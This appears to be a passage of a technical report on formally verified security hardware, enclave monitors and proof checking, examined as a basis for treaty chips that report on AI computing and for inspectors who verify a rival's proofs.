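The simple processor implements part of the RISC-V instruction set, runs one program at a time and does not support self-modifying code. The proof assumes that memory works correctly and that its timing does not depend on the data it stores. The proof does not cover power consumption, timing differences within a clock cycle, physical access or chips whose parts run on different clocks. Free design tools converted the processor into a form that a programmable chip can use, but the researchers have not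 tested it as part of a complete system.

Two other limits matter more for a treaty chip. The analysis tool does not handle code that responds to interrupts or programs that loop forever, except for a loop that does nothing. A chip that sends a report every day would need at least a program that loops forever.

The other limit is that the processor proof counts as public only the wires that show when the chip is ready to send or receive. It counts the data wires as secret and lets them carry anything while the chip is not sending. A device that follows the protocol ignores the data wires at those times, but an inspector with a probe would read them. The treaty parties would have to count the data wires as public too, and prove that those wires carry only the agreed answer.

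### Security devices proved down to their wires

A second line of work at MIT starts from the signals on a device's wires. It concerns hardware security modules, which are small, separate computers that keep a secret and answer a short list of commands. Certificate authorities use them to sign website certificates without exposing the signing key, and phones and USB security keys contain similar devices.

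The work began in 2019 with Notary, a transaction-approval device that runs one application at a time. Notary introduced a tool for translating circuits into a form that a solver can analyse. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) presented Knox, a system for proving that a complete device reveals no more than its specification allows. Parfait, described in Athalye's 2024 thesis, extends Knox to more complicated software.

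#### The real device and the emulator

One of Athalye's examples is a device that stores a backup key and releases it to anyone who enters the right four-digit PIN. Its specification is about a dozen lines long. A wrong PIN produces an error, and after ten wrong guesses in a row the device refuses to answer.

The attacker can set every input wire and read every output wire in every clock cycle. Noninterference is too strict for this device, as it is for the treaty chip, so Knox instead compares two situations:

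1. In the "real world", the attacker is connected to the actual device.
2. In the "ideal world", the attacker is connected to a program called an emulator, which has to imitate the device's wires. The emulator does not have the PIN or the key. It can only send commands to the specification and receive the official answers.

If some emulator can imitate the device perfectly, whatever the attacker does, then the wires reveal nothing beyond the official answers.

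Suppose the device compares PINs one digit at a time and stops at the first mismatch. If the stored PIN is 1337, a guess of 0000 fails at the first digit and a guess of 1234 fails at the second, so the device takes slightly longer to reject 1234. The specification returns "error" in both cases, so the emulator cannot determine which delay to imitate, and the proof fails. If the device always takes the same time, the emulator can wait that long and then send the error. In practice, the emulator can run a copy of the device on dummy data, much like Granite's shadow core.

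The definition also requires correct behaviour. A user who follows the device's communication protocol must get exactly the answers in the specification, even if an attacker sent the device arbitrary signals before it was moved to a safe machine. Athalye calls the whole property "information-preserving refinement".

#### From a short specification to a circuit

Knox alone could not handle software as complicated as public-key cryptography. Parfait splits the proof into steps that go from the specification to a program, then to C code, assembly code and finally the complete chip with the program in its permanent memory. A theorem in Coq shows that if each step preserves the property, so does the whole chain.

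Athalye used Parfait to verify two devices, each on two processors. One device signs certificates with the ECDSA algorithm, and the other uses a secret key to compute password hashes.

| Device | Processor | Specification | Software | Circuit | Time to check the hardware proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate signer | Ibex | 40 lines | 2,300 lines | 13,500 lines | 80 hours |
| Certificate signer | PicoRV32 | 40 lines | 2,300 lines | 3,000 lines | 100 hours |
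| Password hasher | Ibex | 30 lines | 1,000 lines | 13,500 lines | 6 minutes |
| Password hasher | PicoRV32 | 30 lines | 1,000 lines | 3,000 lines | 8 minutes |

Each device also needs about 100 lines describing the communication protocol, which both parties to a treaty would have to read along with the specification.

The signer takes so long to check because Knox follows the circuit through tens of millions of clock cycles, keeping unknown values as symbols instead of numbers, and sends hundreds of millions of queries to a solver. Once the tools existed, writing and verifying the password hasher's software took two hours of human effort. Moving the design from Ibex to PicoRV32 also took two hours and required ten new lines of proof. Athalye gives no comparable figure for the first device and processor, because he developed them along with the tools.

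The proof uses a slightly modified version of Ibex. Athalye changed how the processor resets and replaced its multiplier to make checking faster. Treaty parties would need to manufacture this modified version.

#### Bugs the proof rules out

Athalye lists the kinds of mistakes that would make the proof fail, several of which have occurred in real products. If a PIN device gives its answer before recording a failed guess, an attacker can cut the power in between and keep guessing. The iPhone 5s had a similar bug. In another case, a compiler turned constant-time code for an encryption scheme into code that branched on a secret. Parfait would also catch memory errors, processor faults that affect the program, and multiplication instructions whose timing depends on secret data.

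The requirement affects ordinary programming, such as how the signer handles errors. The signer should return an error for some invalid values, but stopping early would reveal which check had failed. It therefore always computes a full signature, then blanks it out if any check failed. The cryptographic library that Athalye used needed no changes, and the proof confirmed that its functions take constant time on both processors.

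The signer produces 1.1 signatures per second on Ibex, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial devices. Most of the difference comes from the verified compiler, since the same code produces 8.1 signatures per second with an ordinary compiler. The slower speed would hardly matter for a chip that reports once a day.

#### One tool or several

Parfait depends on more trusted software than Granite, whose result is a single theorem in Rocq. Parfait uses three proof systems, Coq, F\* and Rosette, and connects their results with written arguments that no computer has checked. The parties would have to trust these arguments, the proof systems, a solver, two compilers and parts of the Parfait tools.

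Athalye defends the mixture of tools because each suits its own part of the job, and he thinks using only one would have taken far more years of work. Lau and colleagues object that the method verifies one program on one processor as a unit and gives engineers no general way to build and verify the parts separately. Parfait proves only that Ibex correctly runs the program in its permanent memory, not that it executes every program correctly, so any change to the program means checking the hardware again.

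The objection is serious for a general-purpose processor but matters less for a treaty chip, whose program should not change without both parties' agreement. Up to 100 hours of computer time is a small burden when approving a new version.

### The closest thing to a treaty chip

The certificate signer comes close to being a formally verified treaty chip, which no one has built. It runs one fixed program, protects a secret and outputs only what a short specification allows, even if an opponent controls its wires. This resembles Brotz's requirement that treaty equipment have the agreed functionality and no other.

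A chip that reports on computing work might have a specification like this:

```
total = 0

add(measurement):
    total = total + measurement

report():
    answer = (total < LIMIT)
    total = 0
    return answer
```

A Parfait-style proof against this specification would rule out all the hidden circuits considered so far. A chip that answered "below" for every odd total, or lied after receiving a secret signal, would give wrong answers. If a chip replied one cycle late to reveal a bit, no emulator could reproduce its behavior. The host and the inspector could read the few lines of the specification and the short description of the protocol instead of thousands of lines of RTL.

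The chip could also sign its answers so that the inspector could confirm their source. Each ECDSA signature needs a one-time number, and a dishonest chip could hide secret bits in its choice of that number. Athalye's specification removes that choice by computing the number from a stored key and a counter. The chip therefore also needs no random number generator, which Parfait does not support. Zhao (2024), in another MIT thesis, extends the definition to devices with such a generator.

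However, the short specification above has flaws that no proof would reveal. Suppose the limit is 800 billion and the inspector can send commands to the chip. The inspector could add 300 billion just before asking for a report and learn whether the real total is below 500 billion. The host could also cheat by requesting a report at midday and throwing it away. This would reset the total to zero, so the evening report would cover only the work done after midday.

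A usable specification would therefore have to state who may send each command and when. Parfait's definition assumes that a single outside party controls all the wires. A treaty chip would need separate connections for the host's sensors and the inspector, and a clock to mark the reporting periods. Athalye lists clocks, trusted inputs and connections to other devices as future extensions.

The choice of memory affects what engineers can prove, because the proof must cover exactly what happens in every cycle and data sheets for flash memory do not specify its timing that precisely. Athalye used ferroelectric memory, which completes each read or write in a single cycle. A treaty chip that has to keep its total through a power cut would need similar memory.

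## Proving the software and hardware that isolate enclaves

Athalye's certificate signer runs one program on a dedicated chip. It could be cheaper to run treaty software on one of the host's existing servers, next to the AI workloads it has to count. But the host controls the operating system there, and an operating system can normally read and change the memory of every program on the machine, so the host could reset the running total to zero just before each report. The host would also worry about the inspector's program sharing a machine with its AI models.

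One answer is to run the treaty software in an enclave, which keeps it isolated from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. A security monitor, a small piece of privileged software or hardware, creates enclaves and keeps them apart. The operating system still decides when an enclave runs and which memory it gets, but it has to ask the monitor to carry out each step, and the monitor refuses any request that would break the isolation. For a program that counts computing work, the steps would be:

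1. **Create.** The operating system asks for a new, empty enclave and names some free pages of memory (a page is a block of, typically, 4 kilobytes) to hold its records.
2. **Assign memory.** It hands over more pages, filled with the counting program, and the monitor stops all other software from reading or changing them. It can also share ordinary pages with the enclave, through which measurements arrive.
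3. **Finalize.** The monitor fixes the enclave's starting contents and computes a fingerprint of them.
4. **Enter.** The processor switches to the counting program.
5. **Exit.** The program returns an answer, or an interrupt stops it and the monitor saves its registers for later.
6. **Attest.** The monitor vouches for which program is in the enclave.
7. **Destroy.** The operating system stops the enclave and takes its pages back, without getting the secrets that were in them.

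Attestation lets an inspector check that the host is running the agreed program. The program's fingerprint covers the contents, position and permissions of every protected page and the points where the program may start, so it changes if the host alters a single instruction. The enclave gives the monitor some data, such as a public key, and the monitor uses a secret key to compute a code that ties this data to the fingerprint. Anyone who can check the code knows that the public key came from a program with that fingerprint, and can accept reports signed with the matching private key.

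### Komodo

Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions), the first commercial system of this kind, carries out all these steps in the processor. Outsiders cannot inspect the circuits and internal code involved, and changes can take years. Intel specified a second version in October 2014 but three years later had not announced a processor that supported it. Intel published proofs about two high-level models of SGX, but Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues (2017), in *Komodo*, found no formal connection between those models and the chip.

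Komodo relies on the hardware for only four things: protecting a region of memory, keeping the monitor and the enclaves at separate privilege levels, providing a basis for attestation, and supplying random numbers. A monitor written in assembly language for ARM processors does everything else. Because the monitor is software, its developers can change it and verify it again without waiting for a new chip. Adding the main feature of SGX's second version, which lets a running enclave manage its own memory, took six person-months, including the proofs.

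#### The specification

Komodo's specification centers on a table with one entry for each protected page, recording what the page is for and which enclave owns it. For most calls, the specification is a function that takes the table and a request and returns a new table with a success or error code. The proof shows that the assembly code always produces the same result as the function.

The researchers first wrote an unverified monitor in about 650 lines of C and 300 lines of assembly. Its "create" call took two pages and checked that both were free, but not that they were different. An operating system could therefore pass the same page twice and have the monitor use it for two purposes. The researchers discovered this only when they could not prove that the call kept the table consistent. A human reviewer could easily miss such a mistake, even in a program this short.

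The specification assumes that the enclave's program may change any of its registers and any page it is allowed to write to, without describing what the program does. The result therefore holds for every program, including a malicious one.

#### The theorem

Komodo's theorem is a form of noninterference, applied to one monitor call at a time. Let *x* and *y* be two possible states of the machine, and let *x ≈ y* mean that a particular observer cannot tell them apart. Let *x′* and *y′* be the states after the monitor has handled a call. The basic property is:

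if *x ≈ y*, then *x′ ≈ y′*.

The condition at the end of one call is the same as the condition at the start of the next, so the property extends to any number of calls.

For confidentiality, the observer is an operating system working with a malicious enclave. Suppose the counting program's total is 300 billion in *x* and 700 billion in *y*. The operating system can't tell which total the enclave holds, whatever call it makes. For integrity, the observer is the counting program's own enclave, and *x* and *y* differ only in what is outside it. The theorem shows the enclave's contents end up the same in both cases, so nothing outside has influenced them.

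As with the treaty chip, strict noninterference would prevent the enclave from giving an answer. Ferraiuolo and colleagues allow four kinds of exception, modelled on the delimited release of Sabelfeld and Myers. For example, the operating system may learn why an enclave stopped and what value it returned. Each exception applies only at a particular moment. An enclave puts the number of its request to the monitor in register R0, so the monitor may reveal R0 when the enclave makes a request, but not when an interrupt stops it.

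These theorems protect the enclave from the rest of the machine. The host would also want protection from the inspector's enclave. Komodo provides this through its page-table rules, which let an enclave reach only its own protected pages and the ordinary pages that the operating system shares with it. The proof would not protect a host that shared a page containing part of an AI model.

#### Size, effort and assumptions

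Komodo took about two person-years and has around 4,400 lines of specification, 2,700 of code and 18,700 of proof. The specification is longer than the code because it includes a model of the ARM processor, so reading it instead of the code would save an inspector less work than Athalye's 40-line specification would.

To test the monitor with a real application, the researchers ran a small notary program in an enclave. The program keeps a counter, combines its value with each document it receives, signs the result and adds one to the counter, so the signatures prove the order in which the documents arrived. A treaty program could number its reports in the same way, so that an inspector would notice if the host withheld one. The notary ran as fast in the enclave as outside it.

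However, the board used for these tests could not protect memory from the operating system, so the prototype was not secure. Komodo also runs enclaves on only one core, and its attestation works only between enclaves on the same machine. Another trusted enclave would have to pass the result on to convince someone outside the machine, and the researchers had not built one.

The proof for Microsoft's *Project Komodo* monitor assumes the processor is correct, and it doesn't cover leaks through shared hardware such as caches. When the researchers ran the finished monitor, they found bugs in the parts they had trusted or left underspecified. For instance, the program that printed the assembly code used the wrong version of a register, and the monitor lacked some instructions that force the processor to finish earlier operations. The code and proofs are still public, but the project is no longer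 maintained.

### Serval: automating the proof

Komodo needed about seven lines of proof for each line of code. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues eliminated most of this work in *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* (2019). A Serval user writes an interpreter, a program that reads machine instructions one at a time and updates the registers as a processor would. Serval then runs the interpreter with symbols in place of numbers.

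One example is a six-instruction program that finds the sign of a number. If the input is 42, the interpreter returns 1. If the input is an unknown *x*, it returns a formula that equals −1 if *x* is negative, 1 if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. A solver can compare this formula with the specification for every value of *x* at once.

The method works only if every loop has a fixed maximum number of iterations, because otherwise the interpreter might never finish. Monitor calls usually meet this condition, since each does a limited amount of work. The formulas can still become very large, because the interpreter follows every possible branch. Serval has shortcuts that simplify common patterns. Without them, the correctness proofs of both monitors in the study were unfinished after two hours.

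Nelson and colleagues, who included one of Komodo's designers, moved Komodo to a RISC-V processor and verified it in about four person-weeks. They reused much of the original design and code, so a new monitor would take longer. Checking that the 2,310-line monitor matched its specification took about five minutes, and checking its isolation properties took another eight. They verified the final machine code, so an inspector wouldn't have to trust the compiler that produced it.

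The new version left out attestation, which a treaty would need, and the ability of enclaves to manage their own memory. It also proved a different theorem. Komodo's covers everything that happens between the operating system entering an enclave and regaining control, however many steps that takes. Serval cannot express this, so Nelson and colleagues proved a set of conditions on single steps instead. They found it hard to say which theorem was stronger. For instance, the new conditions forbid a monitor call that fills an enclave's memory with zeros. Komodo's noninterference theorem would allow such a call, though another part of Komodo's specification forbids it.

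The choice of theorem also mattered for CertiKOS, another monitor in the same study, whose developers had already proved noninterference in Coq. When a CertiKOS program started another program, the monitor gave the new one the next number in a sequence, and the new program could work out from its number how many others its parent had started. The original theorem allowed this flow of information. Nelson and colleagues discovered it when they tried to prove a different version of noninterference, and they changed the monitor to remove it. Treaty parties would face the same problem if they accepted a proof of "noninterference" without examining which flows the definition allows.

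They also found two bugs in the processor they used. One made it ignore a setting meant to stop programs from reading its performance counters, which count events such as elapsed cycles. Programs that were supposed to be isolated could have used the counters to communicate. The researchers worked around the bug by having the monitor save and restore the counters at every switch.

### A correct monitor on a processor that leaks

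In 2018, researchers disclosed Foreshadow (which Intel calls L1TF), an attack that used the same weakness as Meltdown to read secrets from SGX enclaves.

Suppose the counting program keeps its signing key in an enclave, and the host runs another program that tries to read it. The processor blocks the read, but only after later instructions have briefly used the key and left traces in the cache, as in a Spectre attack. The key can therefore leak even if every check of page ownership is correct.

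According to Lau, the attack extracted the core cryptographic keys from enclaves, including keys used for attestation. A host with such a key could run a program that always reports "below" while producing an attestation for the agreed program. The attack would therefore expose secrets and also leave the inspector unable to rely on reports from that type of machine.

SGX's designers had excluded this kind of leak from the attacks they set out to prevent. Komodo's proof excludes it too, so the theorem would still hold on a processor with the same flaw, even if the enclave's secrets leaked. Later systems from AMD, Intel and Arm include some defenses against timing attacks, but Lau considers their timing channels still open. A proof that rules out these channels has to cover the hardware that enclaves share.

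### MTIsolation: one machine that behaves like several

Lau's MTIsolation provides such a proof for a processor with two RISC-V cores. It requires programs sharing a machine to behave as if each ran on a separate machine, connected only through agreed channels, down to the clock cycle in which each output appears.

The specification describes an imaginary system in which every enclave has its own machine. When a core switches from one enclave to another, the old machine is discarded and a new one starts. The new machine receives only the cycle count, the new enclave's memory and the contents of the core's ordinary registers, which programs can use to pass information to each other. An enclave must therefore clear any secrets from those registers before it exits.

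The imaginary system consists of two separate machines that share no cache, so a secret can't leak through one. If the real chip had such a leak, its outputs would differ from those of the imaginary system, and the proof would fail. The specification therefore doesn't have to mention caches or any other part through which a secret might leak.

#### Partitioning and purging

When two enclaves run at the same time on separate cores, the design has to prevent them from competing for anything. Each enclave has its own region of memory, and a hardware monitor blocks requests outside it. The cores share main memory but take turns using it on a fixed schedule. If one core has nothing to read, its turn goes unused, because giving it to the other core would reveal that the first was idle.

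When a core switches enclaves, it must remove all traces of the old one, much as HyperFlow does when it switches from secret to public work. Lau calls this purging. The monitor lets the next enclave in only after both the core and the memory system have finished purging.

Purging doesn't have to erase every bit. A queue is empty when the markers for its first and last entries coincide, even if its cells still hold old data, and the cache marks its entries as invalid without erasing their data. The proof shows that this leftover data can't affect anything the next enclave does.

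Purging can itself leak information if it takes longer when the old enclave has changed more data. Lau's cache avoids this by invalidating one entry per cycle, whether or not the entry has changed. In general, a designer can make every purge last as long as the slowest one, but this may make switching too slow.

#### Dividing the work between Rocq and a solver

The proof requires constructing the imaginary machines. Lau built the one for the first core by removing the second core's processor from the real design, then showed that the remaining design gave the same outputs in every cycle as the first core of the complete chip.

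A general argument, proved in Rocq, reduces the claim about runs of any length to a claim about a single clock cycle, as in a refinement proof. The Z3 solver checks the single-cycle claim, which is a large but finite problem about circuits.

Lau also divided the single-cycle check by component. The memory system's proof relies on the monitor's guarantee that requests from the two cores never refer to the same memory region. Dividing the check cut the longest solver query from 360 seconds to 95, and most queries took less than a second.

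Rocq accepts the Z3 solver's answers as assumptions, so the trusted computing base (TCB) includes Z3, along with an unverified translation between two versions of the hardware language. Granite, with its single theorem in Rocq, has a smaller TCB. The isolation specification is about 280 lines long, the design is 2,410 lines, and the proof is around 13,000 lines.

#### Adding caches

The first version had no caches. Adding four, two for each core, took three to four weeks, including the proof. Most of the new proof concerned which cache entries were valid and which enclave's memory they came from. The proofs for the cores and the monitor didn't change. Adding a better branch predictor took only about a day, because the proof requires the core to clear its predictions at a switch but doesn't depend on their accuracy.

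Clearing a cache one entry at a time is slow. Lau describes a faster design that looks safe but isn't. Each cache entry stores an "epoch" number, and the processor treats the entry as valid only if this number matches the current epoch. To clear the whole cache, the processor adds 1 to the current epoch.

Suppose the epoch is an 8-bit number. An enclave fills the cache during epoch 7, and after the next switch its entries no longer count as valid. After 256 switches the epoch is 7 again, so any of those entries still in the cache become valid again and can affect a later enclave.

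With a 32-bit epoch, this fault would appear only after more than four billion enclave switches, so neither a test of a hundred switches nor any bounded proof would reveal it. In MTIsolation, the proof fails immediately because a machine that has just started up cannot contain old cache entries.

The designer could repair the cache by clearing it fully just before the epoch returns to 0. But this takes extra time, so an enclave could learn something about how many switches have occurred. The specification would then have to give each new machine the number of switches, and the treaty parties would have to decide whether to accept that leak.

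#### What the isolation theorem leaves out

MTIsolation does not prove that the processor computes correctly, so an inspector would need a separate proof that the count was right.

The theorem also allows an enclave to leak its own secrets through its running time, a kind of leak that Granite rules out. Lau has not yet combined the two methods into one theorem. An enclave in this design keeps its core until it releases it, so a malicious one could run forever. Lau suggests a timer to prevent this. The prototype has run tests and a small password manager in simulation, but it lacks many features of commercial processors.

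### Commercial monitors by late 2026

seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is the oldest verified system in wide use. Its developers completed its first correctness proof in 2009. It isolates programs from one another, much as a monitor does, although it has no enclaves. Nelson and colleagues report that the original effort took 11 person-years, with about 20 lines of proof per line of code.

According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. They have found small errors in every area the proof did not cover, including startup code and assumptions about the hardware and compiler. Multicore versions have also had errors in unverified code. The confidentiality proof applies only between groups of programs that the kernel runs in separate time periods. Treaty parties would therefore need to check that the proof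 covers their exact processor and settings.

Proofs of this size may soon need less human work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 OS kernel on RISC-V with AI agents* (2026) uses AI agents to verify the kernel of xv6, a small operating system written for teaching.

#### Arm

Arm's newer processors can protect whole virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor keeps these machines apart. In 2022, researchers at Columbia University and Arm used Coq to prove that an early version was correct and secure, including when several cores run it at once.

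In their own project, described in 2023, Arm's engineers used a proof assistant to prove security properties of the monitor's specification, a model checker to look for errors in a prototype of the code, and tests to examine how the code behaved on several cores. Their confidence in the prototype therefore rested partly on testing. Neither project's results automatically extend to the firmware that a manufacturer ships.

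#### Intel

Intel has taken a similar approach to protecting virtual machines with its Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Its monitor, the TDX Module, is open source. Huang (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Proofs*, reports that Intel and two universities chose 22 of the module's functions and wrote 418 verification tasks for them. They gave the tasks to six existing tools, and at least one tool solved 59% of them. Many of the other tasks went unsolved because the tools couldn't read code written in the style that firmware requires.

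Functions that are individually correct can still go wrong when used together. To set up a protected machine, the server's software has to create it, configure its encryption key, add memory several times and then initialize it. Researchers at Intel and Princeton University verified eight such sequences, covering 25 functions. They first proved a short summary of what each function requires and guarantees, then checked the sequences using only the summaries. Without the summaries, verifying each sequence took longer than the two-hour limit.

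These proofs cover selected properties and sequences, and Intel has not proved that the whole module isolates virtual machines from one another. The researchers are still extending the method to several cores running at once. Intel also has a team that attacks the module to find weaknesses, but this can't show that none remain.

#### Amazon

Amazon has taken formal verification furthest in a commercial product, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates customers' virtual machines on cloud servers that use its Graviton5 processor. Amazon announced the engine in December 2025, and InfoQ (2026) reported in June that the Graviton5 servers were the first in a major public cloud to have formally verified isolation in production.

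A hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, is normally too large to verify. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how Amazon's engineers moved the isolation code into a separate component, written in a restricted form of the Rust programming language. The rest of the hypervisor must go through this component to reach customers' memory or registers, so an error elsewhere should not expose their data.

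The engineers used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the component follows its specification and preserves confidentiality and integrity. The confidentiality theorem, like Komodo's, compares two states that look the same from outside and allows only stated exceptions. Mulligan (2025) reported in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the models and proofs total about 260,000 lines, and Amazon Science later reported 330,000. The engineers also used the tools Iris and Verus to verify the locks that coordinate several cores.

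Mulligan described the proof in the announcement as covering all operations. At the product's general release, Saidi described a narrower scope in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, consisting of the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Amazon relies on testing for the parts it has not yet verified. The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, and neither Mulligan nor Saidi lists timing among the proved properties. A processor flaw like Foreshadow could therefore defeat the isolation without contradicting the proof.

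Cloud customers can decide whether to trust Amazon's account of its proof, but an inspector would need to examine the proof directly. Amazon has published the general tools it used, and Saidi says the company plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs.

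## Letting the other party check the proof

The inspector has no reason to believe the host's proof that the treaty chip is correct until its own engineers have checked it. They can do this without trusting the host, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Similarly, factoring a very large number can take years of computing, but anyone can multiply the factors together to confirm the answer.

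A proof assistant's kernel checks each step of a proof against a short list of logical rules, whoever wrote it. As long as the kernel works, it will not accept a false theorem, even if the author is careless, dishonest or an AI system.

Each party can run the kernel on its own computers, using an identical copy of the proof. This avoids a problem with physical devices, which both sides want to be the last to inspect. Re-checking is also quick. The main mathematical library for the proof assistant Lean fills 5.9 gigabytes in the form that checkers read, and the official checker takes about 34 minutes to check it, according to the Kernel Arena, a comparison of proof checkers on Lean's website.

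### The procedure

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group, and an inspector should put a rival's proof there too. The inspector's engineers would then:

1. Obtain the complete design, the proof and every library they use. A missing file could contain a definition that makes the theorem meaningless.
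2. Rebuild everything from source. This catches compiled proof files that don't match the source code. The engineers should also generate the RTL again from the proved design and compare it with the RTL that the host plans to manufacture, in case the host proved one circuit and intends to build another.
3. List the axioms (statements accepted without proof) and the admitted steps. In Lean, an author can write "sorry" where a proof is missing. The editor still shows its usual check marks on a later theorem that relies on the gap, but a command that prints the theorem's axioms reveals it.
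4. Re-check the proof with independently written checkers. This catches theorems that bypassed the kernel and errors in any single checker.
5. Read the specification line by line, which catches a true theorem that isn't the one the parties agreed on.
6. Plant faults in the design and see whether the proof fails. This catches a theorem too weak to rule them out.

The inspector should rebuild the proof on an isolated machine, because a Lean proof can run arbitrary programs while it is being built, and a malicious proof could take over the inspector's computer. Lean's tool *comparator* handles this along with much of steps 3 and 4. A trusted person writes a "challenge" file containing the theorem without its proof, and the other party submits a "solution". The tool builds the solution in a sandbox, checks that the theorem and all its definitions match the challenge exactly, and passes the proof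 to several kernels. Treaty parties could write the challenge file together.

Suppose the engineers plant a fault that makes the chip output "below" when the total equals the limit. If the host's proof still passes, the theorem doesn't cover that case. But if the proof fails, the reason may be trivial, since even renaming a wire can break a proof. The engineers should therefore make some harmless changes for comparison, and try to prove that each faulty design violates the theorem. A model checker proves the violation automatically when it finds a counterexample.

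### Bugs in the checkers

Anything follows from a contradiction, so an error that lets someone prove 0 = 1 also lets them prove that a leaking chip is secure. Three ways to produce such false proofs became known between July and September 2026.

One appears in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. For a part at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The company used the two results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that "proved" Fermat's theorem. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used a shortcut that accepts the compiled code's answer as an axiom, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base (TCB). Lean's editor still showed its check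 marks, but the shortcut appeared in the proof's list of axioms.

The corresponding list of assumptions in Rocq would not reveal the flaw described in *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities. Rocq enforces a rule that blocks certain paradoxes. An author can turn the rule off in one part of a proof, and it should come back on afterwards, but the kernel left it off while Rocq reported that it was on. An author could then prove anything with a clean list of assumptions. No fix was available when the entry appeared in August. Granite uses Rocq, so an inspector checking a similar proof should also search the source for the command that turns the rule off.

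The third bug was in Lean's own kernel. According to release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious proof could make the kernel accept any theorem, even under *comparator*. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Developers have since fixed both.

Each additional checker means a dishonest host has to find another bug, and a single proof must exploit all of the bugs. In late November 2026, the Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, including some written in COBOL and Fortran. Nine accepted at least one of the Arena's 97 invalid proofs, while the official checker accepted none. An inspector could also write its own checker and keep it secret, so the host would not know which bugs to exploit. AI may help either side. Trail of Bits found the text-cutting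 bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

### Reading the specification

A proof checker cannot tell whether the theorem matches what the treaty means. Suppose the specification stores the total as a 40-bit number that returns to 0 after 1,099,511,627,775, as it would in ordinary hardware. A host could run enough computing to pass that point and then receive the answer "below", which would be true of the stored total but not of the actual one. The proof would still be valid, because the circuit restarts from 0 as specified.

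A specification can also be vacuous because its assumptions contradict each other, for example if one requires the reset wire to be 1 in the first cycle and another requires it to be 0 in every cycle. The inspector can guard against this by asking for a proof that an ordinary run, in which measurements arrive and the chip reports, satisfies all the assumptions.

Other assumptions may be consistent but false. jmason.ie (2026), a technology blog, describes tests of a program that its developers had proved correct in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the program itself in 105 million runs, but they found two bugs that the proof did not cover. One allowed a denial-of-service attack that no specification had ruled out, and the other was in the supporting software that Lean's proofs assume is correct. seL4's developers still run hundreds of tests for every code change, partly to confirm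 that the specification describes what they intended.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes one way to make a long theorem easier to audit. Each theorem has a "certificate", a simpler statement with a machine-checked proof that it follows from the theorem. For the treaty chip, a certificate might state that when the total is 300 billion and the limit is 800 billion, the answer is "below". A certificate can be weaker than the theorem but never stronger, so a reader who relies on it does not overestimate what was proved. Someone still has to decide whether the certificates cover everything the treaty requires.

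### VIPER

In the 1980s, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, designed a 32-bit processor called VIPER for systems in which a fault could kill people. A 1987 technical paper said that VIPER's developers had proved mathematically that the gate-level designs matched the specification. A 1988 advertisement went further and promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" the specification.

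NASA commissioned *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), which examines the evidence connecting four descriptions of the processor. These describe what each instruction does, the stages of carrying it out, the processor's main blocks, and its gates.

| Connection | Evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to stages | A proof by hand, then a machine-checked proof by Avra Cohn at Cambridge | The final argument for the hardware did not use either proof |
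| Instructions to blocks | A machine-assisted analysis by Cohn | Cohn never finished the proof |
| Blocks to gates | Simulation with over 6,000 input patterns | Nobody proved that the patterns covered every case |

Cohn's finished proof took six months and over a million elementary steps. It showed that the earlier hand proof was invalid because the description of the stages contained errors. For example, the description had the processor check whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one just fetched. In the simulations, the engineers tested the 32-bit arithmetic unit only as eight separate 4-bit slices.

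The specification also had gaps. The top-level description assumed that memory always responded, although VIPER was designed to halt if it didn't. The description also left out resetting the processor, and nobody had shown that its "addition" added signed numbers correctly. The manufacturers kept the gate-level descriptions secret, so the public could not repeat the checks. Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", though they admired the effort and found it more thorough than ordinary engineering.

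John Kershaw, VIPER's project leader, acknowledged in the report's foreword that the proof was incomplete, but he remained confident in the design because of informal arguments, simulation and tests on actual chips. He also argued that nobody can strictly prove anything about a physical device, since devices wear out and break. MacKenzie (1991) wrote in *The fangs of the VIPER* that the controversy revealed "fundamental disagreement about the meaning of 'proof'".

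Kershaw was right about physical devices, but Brock and Hunt's main objection was that the proof about the design itself had missing links. Treaty parties could avoid a similar dispute by recording the evidence for each link from the specification to the chip, and allowing the word "proved" only for links with a recorded proof.

### Proof assistants, model checkers and type checkers

The amount that an inspector has to trust depends on the kind of tool the host used.

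| Evidence | Software to trust | What else the inspector must review |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant (Granite) | Rocq's kernel and a 200-line program that prints the RTL | A contract of about 700 lines, the definition of what an observer sees, and models of memory and the outside world |
| Model checker (Contract Shadow Logic) | The model checker and the software that reads the RTL | The property, its assumptions and the processor's RTL |
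| Type checker (ChiselFlow) | The hardware language's compiler, with about 13,000 added lines, and the Z3 solver | The labels and every declassification |

The processor's RTL appears in the model checker's row because Contract Shadow Logic assumes that the processor computes correctly. Lau and colleagues make the same criticism of LeaVe and UPEC. They also argue that declassifications in typed hardware languages are hard to audit, because each is tied to a particular piece of code and a reader must understand the system in detail to know what information it releases.

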